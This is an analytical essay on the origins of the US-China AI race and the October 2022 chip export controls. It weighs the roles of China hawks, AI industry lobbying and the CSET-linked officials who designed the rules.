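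Nvidia designs its AI chips in America, but TSMC makes them in Taiwan. If Washington had controlled only exports from the United States, a Chinese company could have designed a similar chip and ordered it from TSMC. To prevent this, officials could extend the method they had used on Huawei to particular kinds of chip and to all of China.

Chris McGuire, who led research at the National Security Commission on AI, told The Wire China that his colleagues had noticed a choke point in the chip supply chain. He credited the Trump administration with showing that "we had the regulatory tools to cut the Chinese off".

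The Huawei precedent is some of the best evidence that the China hawks mattered. Without it, the Biden administration would have had to invent the method itself and persuade lawyers and allies that it was legitimate. But the precedent explains only how the controls could work, not why officials aimed them at AI chips.

### Other technologies got similar treatment

One way to test this account is to look at technologies in which the AI risk community had little or no part. If Washington needed that community's warnings before it would treat a Chinese technology as a security threat, it should have left these alone. It did not:

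- **5G:** In August 2018 Congress barred federal agencies from buying equipment from Huawei and ZTE. The Federal Communications Commission later declared both companies threats to national security, as Phenomenal World recounts.
- **Biotechnology:** In December 2020 the rule that restricted SMIC also put AGCU Scientech, a Chinese genetics company, on the Entity List over the abusive collection and analysis of genetic data.
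- **Quantum computing:** On 9 August 2023 Biden ordered the Treasury to prohibit certain American investments in Chinese quantum technology, along with chips and AI, according to a study by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2026) based on interviews with 33 former Biden officials.
- **TikTok:** In April 2024 Biden signed a law requiring the app's Chinese owner, ByteDance, to sell it or face a ban. Trump had tried to ban it by executive order in August 2020.
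- **Electric cars:** In May 2024 Biden raised the tariff on Chinese electric cars from 25% to 100%.

The 5G case is the most useful of these because it came early, concerned spying and dependence on a rival, and grew into a worldwide campaign against one company. Some hawks regard the AI race as its sequel. In American Global Strategies' *America Cannot Surrender Its AI Dominance* (2025), Robert O'Brien, Trump's former national security adviser, argued that Huawei lost the fight over 5G and then rebuilt itself as an AI company.

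TikTok and electric cars show how easily Washington could find a security threat in a consumer product. But the measures against them came after the chip controls, so the fight over AI may have made those measures easier to pass.

Biotechnology and quantum computing are less clean comparisons. The AI risk community's funders also pay for biosecurity work, although AGCU Scientech was listed because of human rights abuses inside China, not fear of a man-made pandemic. The administration that wrote the chip controls also issued the quantum order, which covered AI as well. But the alarm about quantum computing was older than the order. In July 2018 the defence analyst Elsa Kania testified to the House Intelligence Committee, presenting AI and quantum technologies together as frontiers where China might lead (Kania 2018).

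The comparisons make it hard to believe that the AI risk community created Washington's habit of treating Chinese technology as a threat, or that the habit would have disappeared without that community. They are less helpful in explaining the form that policy took, because the measures on 5G, TikTok and cars mostly kept Chinese products out of America, while the chip controls kept an American product out of China at the expense of American companies.

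### Both parties in Congress

Congress also wanted to be tough on China, and often tougher than the president. The defence act of August 2018 passed the House by 359 votes to 54 and the Senate by 87 to 10. It banned federal purchases from Huawei and ZTE, strengthened the review of foreign investment, created the AI commission and gave the Commerce Department the export powers it later used on Huawei. Members had many reasons to vote for a law that funds the armed forces, so these totals are weak evidence of support for any one clause. The House's vote of 352 to 65 in March 2024 for a separate bill to force the sale of TikTok is stronger evidence of its stance on China.

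Fear of China also helped pass measures that would speed up technology at home. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 provided $52.7 billion, mostly for making semiconductors in America. It needed 60 votes in the Senate and got 64. According to the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, presenting the bill as a response to China helped win over mainstream Republicans such as Todd Young and Lindsey Graham. Supporters could therefore win a large industrial policy by citing Chinese competition, without having to persuade Congress that AGI was close.

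When the October 2022 controls appeared, both parties welcomed them and Republicans asked for more. In a 2023 review, Michael McCaul, the Republican chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, accused the Bureau of Industry and Security of too often putting commercial interests before national security. This shows that the controls had political support once they existed, but not that Congress would have thought of them.

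### Named companies and a whole country

Critics of the AI risk community can accept nearly all of this and still point to the change in US policy in October 2022. TIME described Biden as having "intensified a policy that began during Trump's first term", but the earlier policy differed in scope and purpose.

Most of the first-term measures named particular companies. Huawei could not get advanced chips without a licence, but Chinese AI developers that had not been named could still buy the best chips from American companies. The 2022 rules applied to all of China, including companies with no known connection to the military.

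The purpose changed as well. For years officials had tried to keep China one or two generations behind in semiconductors, an approach known as "n minus 2". That September, Jake Sullivan announced that the Biden administration would instead keep the largest lead it could. According to Carnegie's study, the reasoning was that a developer can train AI on many older chips instead of fewer new ones, so keeping China two generations behind would no longer hold back its AI. Someone hostile to China would make this argument only if they also believed that computing power largely determines what AI can do, and that what AI can do will matter enormously.

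Tarun Chhabra, who worked on the controls in Biden's White House, sees less of a break with the past. In ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition*, he said the United States and its allies had never tried to keep the Soviet Union just two generations behind. That idea became popular only after the Soviet collapse, when America had no comparable enemy. If he is right, the return of a great-power rival would be enough to explain the change of purpose. But Chhabra also said language model development was "a big focus" of the 2022 controls, which suggests AI affected the timing or the target. He now works for Anthropic, which supports strict controls.

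The disagreement inside the Biden administration is further evidence that distrust of China did not by itself determine policy. Carnegie found that Treasury officials also distrusted China, but many thought it safer to keep Chinese companies dependent on American technology, because a ban would push Beijing to make its own chips. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo also leaned towards a narrower policy, though she and the Treasury officials saw China much as their colleagues did.

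One reasonable argument that the race would have happened anyway is that Washington tended to widen restrictions that failed. It put Huawei on an export blacklist in 2019, found that foreign factories were still supplying the company, and extended the rule twice in 2020. Even with no interest in AGI, Washington might have noticed that unlisted Chinese companies were buying chips for the army and responded with a countrywide ban. It had already pressed the Dutch to block sales of ASML's best chipmaking machines to any buyer in China.

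That precedent, however, cost a Dutch company sales. A ban on AI chips would have hurt Nvidia, an American company that earned 21% of its revenue in China in 2022, so a president would have needed a stronger reason to impose it. Hawks might have found one in Chinese weapons programmes, but perhaps not by October 2022.

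## The case that the AI industry sold the race

AI companies had their own reasons to talk about China. A race could bring them government contracts, public help with data centres and lighter regulation. A third account therefore puts most of the responsibility on industry, which promoted the race because it was good for business.

*When the chips are down* (2026), a paper by Ó hÉigeartaigh, Liu, Snell and Hashim, makes this case most fully. Liu retold much of it in the Transformer article of May 2026. Liu collects what technology executives have told officials and the public since 2017, in testimony, advertisements, essays and formal submissions, and compares it with what their companies wanted. Liu also traces financial and employment ties between companies and the White House. Samm Sacks, of the think tank New America, told Liu of an "open secret" in Washington: "attach the word China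 to anything and you can get it done".

Liu's article argues that companies took up an existing fear of China, amplified it and profited from it, which is a narrower claim than its headline suggests. Liu accepts that some executives sincerely fear China, dates American alarm to China's 2017 plan, and says that concern about AGI partly drove Biden's policy. Ó hÉigeartaigh, quoted by Rendall and colleagues, makes the stronger claim that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". But "US-associated actors" could include generals and AI risk campaigners as well as companies.

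Rendall and colleagues compare the technology lobby to earlier groups that could exaggerate foreign threats because they profited from rivalry and had information that others lacked. The comparison is plausible because few officials could check an executive's claims about a Chinese laboratory.

This account also comes from people with a stake in the answer. Coefficient Giving is Transformer's main funder and also funds the Tarbell Center, where Liu is a resident journalist. Hashim, who co-wrote the paper, edits Transformer. An account that blames companies suits Coefficient Giving. But Liu names two of its grantees, CSET and RAND, among the organizations that seem to have shaped Biden's policy, and most of the examples are public statements that anyone can check.

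### What the companies asked for and what they got

The earliest case is from 2017. According to Transformer, citing the New Yorker, Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars in government funding to keep up. One official later concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch". The pitch appears to have failed, since Transformer mentions no funding that followed.

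Mark Zuckerberg wanted to limit regulation. In April 2018 senators questioned him about Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had obtained the data of millions of Facebook users. He warned that if American companies could not innovate in areas such as facial recognition, they would fall behind Chinese competitors. According to VentureBeat's *Mark Zuckerberg is betting AI will address Facebook's biggest problems*, he also said in that answer that companies should obtain "special consent" for face recognition, so he was not asking senators to leave the technology alone.

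Zuckerberg had prepared a similar argument against breaking up Facebook. A news photographer captured his notes, from which AI Now Institute quotes the line "break up strengthens Chinese companies". Facebook has not been broken up, and Congress has not passed a general privacy law. But the argument did not persuade the Federal Trade Commission, which sued in December 2020 to separate Facebook from Instagram and WhatsApp.

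Palantir and Scale AI, two companies that sell AI to the armed forces, wanted the Pentagon to buy more of it. In April 2023 Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, told senators that the Pentagon should spend at least 5% of its budget on capabilities that would "terrify our adversaries". That would come to over $40 billion a year, out of a budget of more than $800 billion.

The transcript of that hearing, the Senate Armed Services Committee's *The State of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Applications* (2023), complicates the case against industry. Sankar talked about a "critical race" but did not name China in his opening statement. Jason Matheny, the head of RAND, who spoke just before him, did name China and asked for strong export controls on advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment. He also wanted the government to make companies report large training runs, which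 someone who only wanted American AI to move faster would be unlikely to support.

In July 2023 Alexandr Wang, then the chief executive of Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much as the United States on developing AI tools. He called AI "China's Apollo project", Time reported. But the subcommittee's chairman, Mike Gallagher, was already persuaded. In opening remarks published by WisPolitics, he said he had "become convinced" that the Chinese Communist Party would probably use AI "for evil" if it won the race. The hearing's official record, the House Armed Services Committee's *Man and Machine* (2023), also includes an essay by Wang on winning "the AI war" and another by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen.

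Transformer reports that Palantir won Pentagon contracts worth up to $10 billion and Scale won a $249 million deal. The Pentagon's request for AI funding rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. But Scale got its deal in 2022, the year before Wang testified to the subcommittee, and the 2024 request was far below the share of the budget that Sankar wanted. In January 2025, the day after Trump's inauguration, Wang told the president in a full-page newspaper advertisement that "America Must Win the AI War".

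Regulation was again at issue in 2024, when California considered SB 1047, a bill that would have required companies to test powerful AI models for safety before releasing them. Andreessen's firm, Andreessen Horowitz, paid for a website warning that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". The legislature passed the bill anyway, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. His stated objection was that it singled out the largest models regardless of how risky their uses were. Fear of China may have contributed to the veto, but so may fear of losing AI companies to other states.

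OpenAI's requests to the White House in 2025 match the results more closely than any others. The company submitted them after the Trump administration invited comments on its planned AI Action Plan. The submission mentioned China more than 30 times and referred to it in every proposal, according to Transformer. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes OpenAI's warning of a Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030". The company's requests included faster construction of data centres, more use of AI in government and looser copyright limits on training data.

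The plan published in July promised the first two, along with fewer regulatory barriers and pressure on states not to regulate AI. Transformer's list of the measures doesn't include copyright. But Trump had revoked Biden's AI order before his administration asked for comments, so OpenAI was to some extent lobbying an administration already inclined to agree. Google also wrote of a "global AI competition" in its submission.

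The last case is election spending. In August 2025 Greg Brockman of OpenAI and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz launched Leading the Future, a super PAC, which is a group that can raise and spend unlimited money on American elections as long as it does not coordinate with candidates. It raised over $100 million and promised to support "pro-AI" candidates and oppose policies that would help China achieve "global AI superiority". Meta started two more super PACs, one to shape AI policy in California and another to back state candidates who share its views. Meta also funds the American Edge Project, an advocacy group that ran advertisements in 2025 warning of a race with China. Its chief executive argued that a patchwork of state laws would let China surge ahead.

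The super PACs' influence is harder to determine, because election results have many causes. Their money was for the November 2026 midterms and came too late to explain the Action Plan or anything before it. It could still make the race posture harder to reverse, if politicians learn that questioning the race can hurt them in elections.

### What senators heard

Company witnesses also had a chance to shape how Congress understood AI. In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) examined six hearings on AI that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, where 21 witnesses gave about 15 hours of testimony. Leach used thematic analysis, which groups passages of text by the ideas in them.

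Leach found three beliefs that industry witnesses often expressed and senators shared: that AI would bring enormous benefits, that nobody could stop it, and that American AI companies advance the country's values and interests. Leach calls the third belief "AI nationalism." Together these beliefs make a case for racing, because if AI is coming anyway and will be enormously valuable, the remaining question is who builds it.

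William Dally of Nvidia spoke of "preserving the U.S. lead". Rijul Gupta, the head of a smaller AI company, warned senators against adopting Chinese-style regulation. Senator Chris Coons worried that China was insisting that AI reinforce its Communist Party's values.

Leach concludes that industry laid out this nationalism and the senators then took it up, but the order of the quotations does not support that. Coons spoke at the first hearing, Dally at the third and Gupta at the fifth. The evidence on inevitability has the same problem. Leach quotes Dally as saying that the AI genie was already out of the bottle, but Senator Cory Booker had used the same image two hearings earlier. The senators may have heard these ideas from companies in private or reached them on their own.

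The witnesses were also more mixed than Leach suggests in calling them "overwhelmingly" from the technology industry. Leach lists eight of the 21 as in the industry and five more as having a partial or past connection to it. Those five include Yoshua Bengio, an AI scientist who had signed an open letter calling for a pause in AI development, and Helen Toner of CSET. Leach therefore counts some of the AI risk community's best-known voices partly as industry. Leach was also the only coder and did not count how often each idea came up, so we can't tell whether China was a constant theme or an occasional one.

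### The same argument against antitrust and privacy laws

The race argument also appeared in disputes unrelated to AGI. In 2023 AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, described how those companies and their allies had used it against antitrust and privacy laws. In 2019 Sheryl Sandberg, then Facebook's second-in-command, contrasted the pressure on American companies with the position of Chinese ones, which she said were "not going to be broken up".

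In 2021 the House was considering bills to restrain the biggest online platforms. A trade association whose members included Amazon, Apple, Google and Facebook published a paper that presented the bills as threats to national security. The association argued, among other things, that the bills would force American companies to share data with foreign ones and would restrict American mergers but not those of foreign rivals. Twelve former senior defence officials then signed a letter in which they made similar arguments. Politico found that all twelve had ties to organisations that the big technology companies funded or had links with.

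The privacy version of the argument depended on the assumption that Chinese companies could use people's data freely. In 2022 a vice president of the US Chamber of Commerce warned that a proposed federal privacy law could make American companies less competitive in the "global race with China" over AI. AI Now replied that China was building up its own data protection laws. Beijing had also been getting tougher on monopolies, including those of Alibaba and Tencent, which Sandberg did not anticipate in her comparison.

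Neither the privacy law nor the main antitrust bills passed, but most bills fail, so this is weak evidence that the argument worked. The argument fared badly in the White House. In his July 2021 order on competition, Biden rejected the idea that America should tolerate its own monopolies to compete with foreign ones.

AI Now described the race as perhaps the most effective argument for government support of AI and related technologies such as semiconductors. Some of that support was likely to go to the largest AI companies. The proposed National AI Research Resource, for example, would give researchers around the country access to data and compute. Its backers presented it as a way to democratise AI, but AI Now expected the government to rent the infrastructure from the companies that already dominated the industry.

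This evidence matters for the but-for test because it does not involve the AI risk community. Companies facing a break-up or a privacy law had good reason to talk about China, whether or not anyone in Washington worried about AI catastrophe. So some of the race rhetoric would almost certainly have existed without that community.

### Did the lobbying change anything?

Most of this evidence shows that companies used an argument, not that the argument changed policy. Evidence of influence would include officials who changed their minds, or policies that would have failed without the companies' help. The reactions described so far provide little of it, because Gallagher was already convinced, the intelligence official rejected the argument, and Biden rejected it in his competition order.

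Sacks's remark about attaching the word "China" to anything raises the same difficulty. It suggests that the argument worked, but also that Washington was receptive before the companies made it. Companies that want government contracts will naturally use arguments that officials already believe.

The race may also serve as a justification for decisions officials have made for other reasons. In Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI race*, a discussion from June 2026, one speaker called the race something of a "rationalization of policy" after the fact and denied that it motivated most of what the United States did. If so, the companies' talk of China did more to give sympathetic officials a public justification than to persuade them.

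Industry also had more direct ways to influence policy. Among Trump's leading AI advisers, David Sacks had invested in Palantir, Meta, Amazon and xAI, Sriram Krishnan had been a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, and Michael Kratsios had been a managing director at Scale AI. Nvidia, Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta each gave $1 million to Trump's inauguration fund. This evidence resembles the case against the AI risk community, which also runs from money to government posts to policy, and it has the same weakness. An investor who dislikes regulation might oppose it in office without prompting from a former employer.

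The industry account explains the race rhetoric and the push to speed up AI development at home fairly well, since companies publicly promoted the rhetoric and stood to gain from help with development. There is less evidence that it explains the reluctance to cooperate. One piece of evidence is the American Edge Project's response to Senator Bernie Sanders, who had called for international cooperation on AI regulation on a panel with two Chinese scientists. The group's chief executive said that Chinese propaganda was trying to stop Americans from building data centres, and that lawmakers who asked for more regulation were "walking right into it".

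Much of the industry opposed denying technology to China. Nvidia called export controls "misguided" and argued that America wins by "sharing our technologies with the world". A trade association representing Amazon, Meta and Microsoft resisted stronger controls. In the clearest case of a company changing US policy towards China, Nvidia's Jensen Huang convinced Trump to allow sales of the H20 chip again, according to Phenomenal World. Washington imposed the October 2022 controls despite the cost to Nvidia, so the industry's wishes are a poor explanation for them.

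### Where Anthropic belongs

Anthropic belongs to both the AI industry and the AI safety movement. It is a large AI company that would benefit if its Chinese rivals had fewer chips, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, is the only current head of an AI company whom Transformer names as calling for tighter export controls. But its founders were researchers who left OpenAI because they were alarmed by how fast OpenAI was progressing, and it received early money from effective altruists. In 2025 a founder and former chief executive of Open Philanthropy joined Anthropic.

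Leach counts Dario Amodei, Anthropic's CEO, as a technology industry witness. If Anthropic is part of the industry, then the industry was divided over export controls, with Anthropic for them and Nvidia against. Companies would then share responsibility for all four parts of the race posture, and the AI risk community's part in later campaigns for the controls would be mostly the work of think tanks.

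If Anthropic counts as safety-linked instead, the rest of the industry looks much more united. The companies that Transformer describes mainly wanted contracts, light regulation at home or freedom to sell abroad, while the private pressure to deny China chips came largely from the AI risk community. That community then bears more responsibility for keeping and tightening the chip controls, but not for the campaigns against antitrust laws or SB 1047.

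Amodei's support for export controls doesn't show whether he was acting out of concern for safety or commercial interest. Someone who feared that China would misuse advanced AI would want to restrict its chips, and so would someone who wanted to weaken a competitor. Support for domestic regulation should be a better test, since a company that only wanted profit would usually oppose it, but some critics Bordelon interviewed suspected Anthropic of wanting rules that smaller competitors could not afford to follow. It seems most sensible to treat Anthropic's lobbying as both safety advocacy and industry lobbying, but to count it only once when adding up the two.

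How Anthropic is classified also affects the SB 1047 case. In July 2024 Anthropic asked California legislators to amend the bill, and they adopted many of its changes. In August it told Newsom that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. If Anthropic counts as industry, then companies were divided over that bill as well as over export controls. The classification matters little for the October 2022 controls, because the Amodei statements that Transformer cites came later.

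OpenAI is also hard to classify. Open Philanthropy once gave it $30 million, so if funding alone makes an organisation safety-linked, the company behind Altman's 2017 pitch was safety-linked too.

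## Who wrote the October 2022 chip controls, and why

Industry lobbying does not explain the October 2022 controls, so it makes more sense to examine the views of the officials who designed them. Much of what they wrote before joining the government is public, and several have since explained their reasons in interviews.

### What Open Philanthropy paid for

In January 2019 Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $55 million over five years to set up CSET under Jason Matheny. It explained its reasons in *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* (2019). It thought American security officials cared too much about technological superiority, which does not prevent accidents. It also worried about unintended dangers, such as arms races, and thought that "the single-minded pursuit of technological superiority could make such risks much worse".

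On paper, then, CSET was founded to counter racing. Open Philanthropy also listed its doubts: it might be too early to give useful advice, CSET might prompt hasty regulation, and much depended on Matheny staying. Open Philanthropy did not list the possibility that CSET's own analysts would recommend holding China back.

One of CSET's stated goals was to prepare its staff for important policy jobs, so their later move into the White House was a success by the funder's standard. But most of the founding team had backgrounds in security, not in the AI risk community. Helen Toner had worked for Open Philanthropy, but others came from the CIA, the Department of Homeland Security and the Pentagon, and Ben Buchanan was a scholar of cybersecurity. Matheny had both backgrounds. Open Philanthropy believed he broadly shared its interest in doing as much good as possible, and he had run the American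 intelligence agencies' research organisation.

Two more grants in 2021, of $8 million and $38.9 million, took the total above $100 million.

### CSET wanted to keep selling China chips

In early 2020, CSET's analysts made three proposals for export controls, none of which included the broad ban on AI chips that Washington imposed in October 2022.

Flynn (2020), in *Recommendations on Export Controls for Artificial Intelligence*, compared the things a government might restrict: software, algorithms, data, chips and the machines that make chips. He expected controls on general-purpose software to fail because companies give most of it away. He considered the chip-making machines a much better target because only a few companies make them, nearly all in the United States and allied countries, and the largest machines are too big and too rare to smuggle easily.

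Flynn thought broad controls on AI chips would backfire unless the US government first restricted the machines used to make them. His example was TaihuLight, a Chinese supercomputer. Washington had stopped Intel from supplying Xeon processors for it, so the builders used a Chinese processor instead, and TaihuLight was the world's fastest computer for two years. According to Flynn, the ban gave China's chip industry valuable experience and hundreds of millions of dollars that Intel would otherwise have earned.

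Two months later, Khan and Flynn (2020) worked out the policy in more detail in *Maintaining China's Dependence on Democracies for Advanced Computer Chips*. The United States, Japan and the Netherlands together supplied over 90% of the market for chipmaking equipment, and China supplied about 2%. Khan and Flynn estimated that if the three countries refused to sell the most important machines, China's share of the world's chipmaking capacity would fall from 15.2% to 10.6%, or from 3% to 0.2% after adjusting for the quality of the chips.

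They still wanted democracies to sell China finished chips for peaceful commercial use and to refuse only the army and the surveillance agencies. These sales were meant to give the democracies leverage, because a China that could not make advanced chips would have to buy them, and the sellers could cut off a particular weapons laboratory. If the democracies refused to sell to anyone in China, they would give Chinese chipmakers a captive market.

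The third proposal came in *Agile Alliances* (Imbrie, Fedasiuk and colleagues, 2020), a longer report on alliances. Tarun Chhabra was one of its five authors. They worried mainly that China and Russia would use AI for censorship and surveillance and sell the methods abroad. The third of the report's ten recommendations was to "exploit hardware chokepoints", again to keep China dependent on imported AI chips.

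The October 2022 controls followed these papers closely on chipmaking machines but departed from them on chips. That departure counts against Jacobin's charge that CSET directed the policy, because CSET had published advice to keep selling chips to most Chinese buyers. The departure was smaller than it looks, because Flynn had objected to chip controls without controls on machines, and the 2022 rules imposed both together. But China could still buy Dutch and Japanese machines, because Washington had not yet secured matching restrictions from those countries.

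Between early 2020 and 2022, at least two things could have changed the analysts' minds. One was evidence that AI improves predictably as developers use more compute, a pattern researchers call scaling laws. The other was a loss of faith in the distinction between civilian and military buyers. Chhabra told ChinaTalk that Chinese technology companies stopped resisting the security services after Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, disappeared from public view in late 2020. Anyone who believed this had a reason to ban sales to the whole country, whatever they thought about AGI.

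### Buchanan's argument about compute

Buchanan's early work focused more on why chips mattered than on their supply. In July 2019, as a CSET fellow, Buchanan (2019) told the Senate Banking Committee that export controls depend on a good fit between the legal tool and the technology. A year later, *The AI triad and what it means for national security strategy* (Buchanan, 2020) described modern AI as the product of computing power, algorithms and data. That summer, Buchanan urged Washington in *Foreign Affairs* to stop worrying about data and concentrate on computing power.

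Others had similar ideas. Leung, Fischer and Dafoe (2019) had already taken up the subject in *Export Controls in the Age of AI*, and two of them worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. CSIS's *AI Export Controls for National Security* proposed restricting chipmaking equipment to stop rivals from accelerating their AI. CSIS is an old Washington think tank with no special connection to effective altruism, so the general idea was available outside the AI risk community. However, the paper cited OpenAI as well as the Pentagon for the claim that compute drives progress.

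The National Security Commission on AI gave the idea official backing. Besides Eric Schmidt, its 15 members included Andy Jassy of Amazon, Safra Catz of Oracle, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and Robert Work, a former deputy defence secretary. Matheny had the clearest ties of any member to the AI risk community. In its final report of March 2021, the commission recommended working with the Dutch and the Japanese to deny China the most advanced chipmaking machines.

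The commission wanted the United States to stay two generations ahead in microelectronics. Eighteen months later, the Biden administration adopted a more ambitious goal, which was to seek the largest possible lead. The commission helps explain the restrictions on chipmaking machines, but not the administration's choice of that goal.

### The group in the White House

In ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, an interview recorded in late 2025, Buchanan said work on the controls began in 2021, when a small group arrived at the White House convinced that computing power was central. He named Chhabra, Saif Khan, Chris McGuire, Teddy Collins and himself.

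All five had earlier ties to CSET or the commission. Chhabra, Khan and Buchanan had written for CSET, and Imbrie and colleagues thanked Collins for feedback on their report. McGuire had led research at the commission. Matheny also worked in the White House for much of this time but left for RAND before the rules appeared.

The group's first task was to win over Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser. Buchanan said Sullivan gave them "a lot of rope" while most of the government was occupied with Covid, Afghanistan and then Ukraine. They also had to persuade other departments, which took much longer than Buchanan expected. At one meeting, somebody addressed him as "Professor Buchanan" and told him that he had worked out the theory but the government was concerned with practice.

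The Commerce Department had to issue the rules, so the group needed Alan Estevez at the Bureau of Industry and Security. Graham Webster interviewed more than ten people for WIRED's investigation, and his account of how the policy came about includes a breakfast with Estevez.

The US government restricted particular companies before it issued the October controls. CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI* recounts that the public learned on 1 September 2022 that the government had restricted Nvidia's and AMD's sales of high-end AI chips to China. The partial disclosure caused confusion and weeks of criticism.

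On 16 September, Sullivan explained the broader policy in a speech to the Special Competitive Studies Project, a group Schmidt had set up to continue the commission's work. He rejected the old aim of staying a couple of generations ahead and said that for foundational technologies such as advanced logic and memory chips, "we must maintain as large of a ..." (Sullivan 2022, *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*).

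Sullivan did not mention AGI or AI escaping human control in the speech. He listed AI with microelectronics and quantum information systems as one of three families of important technologies. The other two were biotechnology and clean energy. Citing the war in Ukraine, he said restrictions had forced Russia to use chips from dishwashers in military equipment. He concluded that export controls could wear down an enemy's forces as well as prevent the spread of technology.

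Only months before the chip rules, the Russian example gave any official already worried about China a new reason to use export controls, and that reason had nothing to do with the AI risk community.

### The rules and their official reasons

The Bureau issued the controls three weeks after the speech. According to Arnold & Porter's *US Government Expands Export Controls* (2022), officials at a public briefing on 13 October used Sullivan's phrase about the largest possible lead to explain them. The main restrictions were these:

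- **Chips:** Exporters needed a licence to send China certain advanced chips, or computers containing them.
- **Supercomputers:** Exporters also needed a licence for goods going into Chinese supercomputers.
- **Factories:** The same applied to equipment for Chinese factories that made advanced chips. For processors this meant 14 or 16 nanometres and below. The Bureau would normally refuse if the factory was Chinese-owned, and would decide case by case if it belonged to a multinational.
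- **People:** Americans could no longer help such factories develop or produce advanced chips without a licence.
- **Foreign goods:** The Bureau extended to advanced chips and supercomputers the method it had used on Huawei.

Judging by the rule's technical definition of an AI chip, its drafters could have wanted to limit the training of large AI models, the simulation of nuclear explosions, or both. The definition covered chips that combined great processing power with very fast connections to other chips, at least 600 gigabytes a second. Fast connections matter both when developers link thousands of chips to train one large AI model and when a supercomputer simulates a nuclear explosion.

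The Bureau of Industry and Security's press release, *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), gave three reasons for the controls. It said China was using these chips and supercomputers to produce advanced weapons, including weapons of mass destruction; to make military decisions faster and more accurately and improve autonomous military systems; and to commit human rights abuses. Thompson Hine's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule to Implement Additional Export Controls* (2022) adds that officials pointed to China's rapid progress on exascale supercomputers, which perform at least a billion billion calculations a second.

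These reasons did include AI. Thea Kendler, a senior Commerce official, cited China's wish to lead the world in AI by 2030 and said the country used AI and supercomputers to watch its own citizens and modernise its army. So officials presented AI as a tool of the Chinese state, not as something that might be dangerous no matter who had it.

### What the officials say moved them

Former officials gave Webster a wider range of motives. Some were thinking of AGI, some of more specific dangers from AI, and some of hypersonic missiles. Only hypersonic missiles are plainly among the official reasons.

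The officials could have supported the controls for different reasons without hiding anything. A Pentagon official who worried about missiles and a White House official who expected AGI could both back the same limit on chips. That makes it harder to tell which motive caused the controls, because either might have been enough alone.

Chhabra is the frankest about how the motives fitted together. He told ChinaTalk that language models were a big focus, but weapons were easier for people to understand. The same chips go into computers that model nuclear explosions and help design weapons. Chhabra said they were used this way, but not at a scale that export controls would really affect. His interviewer suggested that perhaps 1 or 2% of the chips had such uses.

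On this account, the official reasons were true but too narrow to explain the policy. Weapons laboratories need relatively few chips, and a government that cared only about them would hardly have closed the whole Chinese market. But if a laboratory can get chips through a civilian company, the only way to stop it may be to cut off all Chinese buyers.

Chhabra's earlier writing doesn't settle the matter. In 2020 he and his co-authors worried about surveillance, censorship and military power, and language models played no part in their case for controlling chips. He may have changed his mind by 2022, or he may now remember the controls as more concerned with language models than they were, since he works for a company that makes them. He says he has been a Cold War enthusiast since childhood, and he credits Matt Pottinger, who worked on China policy in Trump's first White House, with starting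 the fight over technology in 2018 and 2019. Chhabra has ties to CSET, but he would probably have favoured a hard line on China without it.

Buchanan gives AI a larger role. He became interested in it around 2015 and became convinced between 2018 and 2020 that computing power was important. In his view, the strongest evidence was a 2020 paper on scaling laws by Dario Amodei and others who later founded Anthropic. OpenAI's language model GPT-3 followed in May 2020 and suggested that large investments in compute would be worthwhile. He said none of this was proof, but it was enough for him and others who were about to join the administration. They put the controls in place less than two months before ChatGPT appeared, and he is proud that they acted "before the whole world woke up".

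Even so, Buchanan insists that the chip controls "don't need AGI assumptions to be smart policies". The group justified them by citing nuclear weapons, code-breaking and other uses of the same chips, and he maintains that all of this was true. He calls the policy long overdue whatever one thinks of AGI, and says the same of the CHIPS Act, which he regards as a law about supply chains.

These statements are about whether the policy was justified, not why it happened. By Buchanan's own account, the group acted in 2021, when few others cared, because it believed computing power would transform AI. The controls may have been justified on other grounds, but without that belief the group might not have pursued them when it did.

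Buchanan also has something to gain from saying that AGI was unnecessary to the case for the controls. If they depended on a forecast of AGI, anyone who doubted the forecast could dismiss them, and foreign governments could call the official reasons a pretext. He disclosed in the interview that he advises Anthropic, which supports strict controls. The other half of his story, in which a few people saw the future early, also flatters him, but his articles from 2020 support it and are better evidence than an account given in 2025.

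His account is weaker on how early the policy was worked out. He said that many of the group had written about it in 2019 and 2020 and that the theory was "worked out long before". By then they had worked out the importance of compute and the weakness of China's chip industry. But when Khan and Flynn applied the theory in 2020, they concluded that China should still be able to buy chips for peaceful use.

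Sullivan's later statements are also uncertain evidence of what he thought in October 2022. In The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025), he defended the controls by saying that frontier AI would bring military and intelligence advantages that America should never surrender. He has also said that he took the possibility of transformative AI in the near future very seriously while in office. But he remained in office until January 2025, long after ChatGPT had changed the discussion. His September 2022 speech is a safer guide to what he was willing to say then, and in it he treated AI as one of several technologies.

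Neither Buchanan nor Chhabra says he wanted the controls because AI might escape human control. The closest statement in CSET's published work is in *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains*, which suggests that democracies could use their dominance of chip production to ensure that technologies such as AI develop "safely and ethically". The best-supported conclusion is that a belief in the power of compute shaped the controls, and that this belief had spread early in and around the AI risk community. There is much weaker evidence that fear of catastrophe shaped the controls.

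### Buying time

Some people who fear an AI catastrophe nevertheless support the controls, because they think a lead in compute gives developers in the leading country time to be careful. They reason that if building the most powerful AI requires huge numbers of advanced chips, a country without those chips will build it later.

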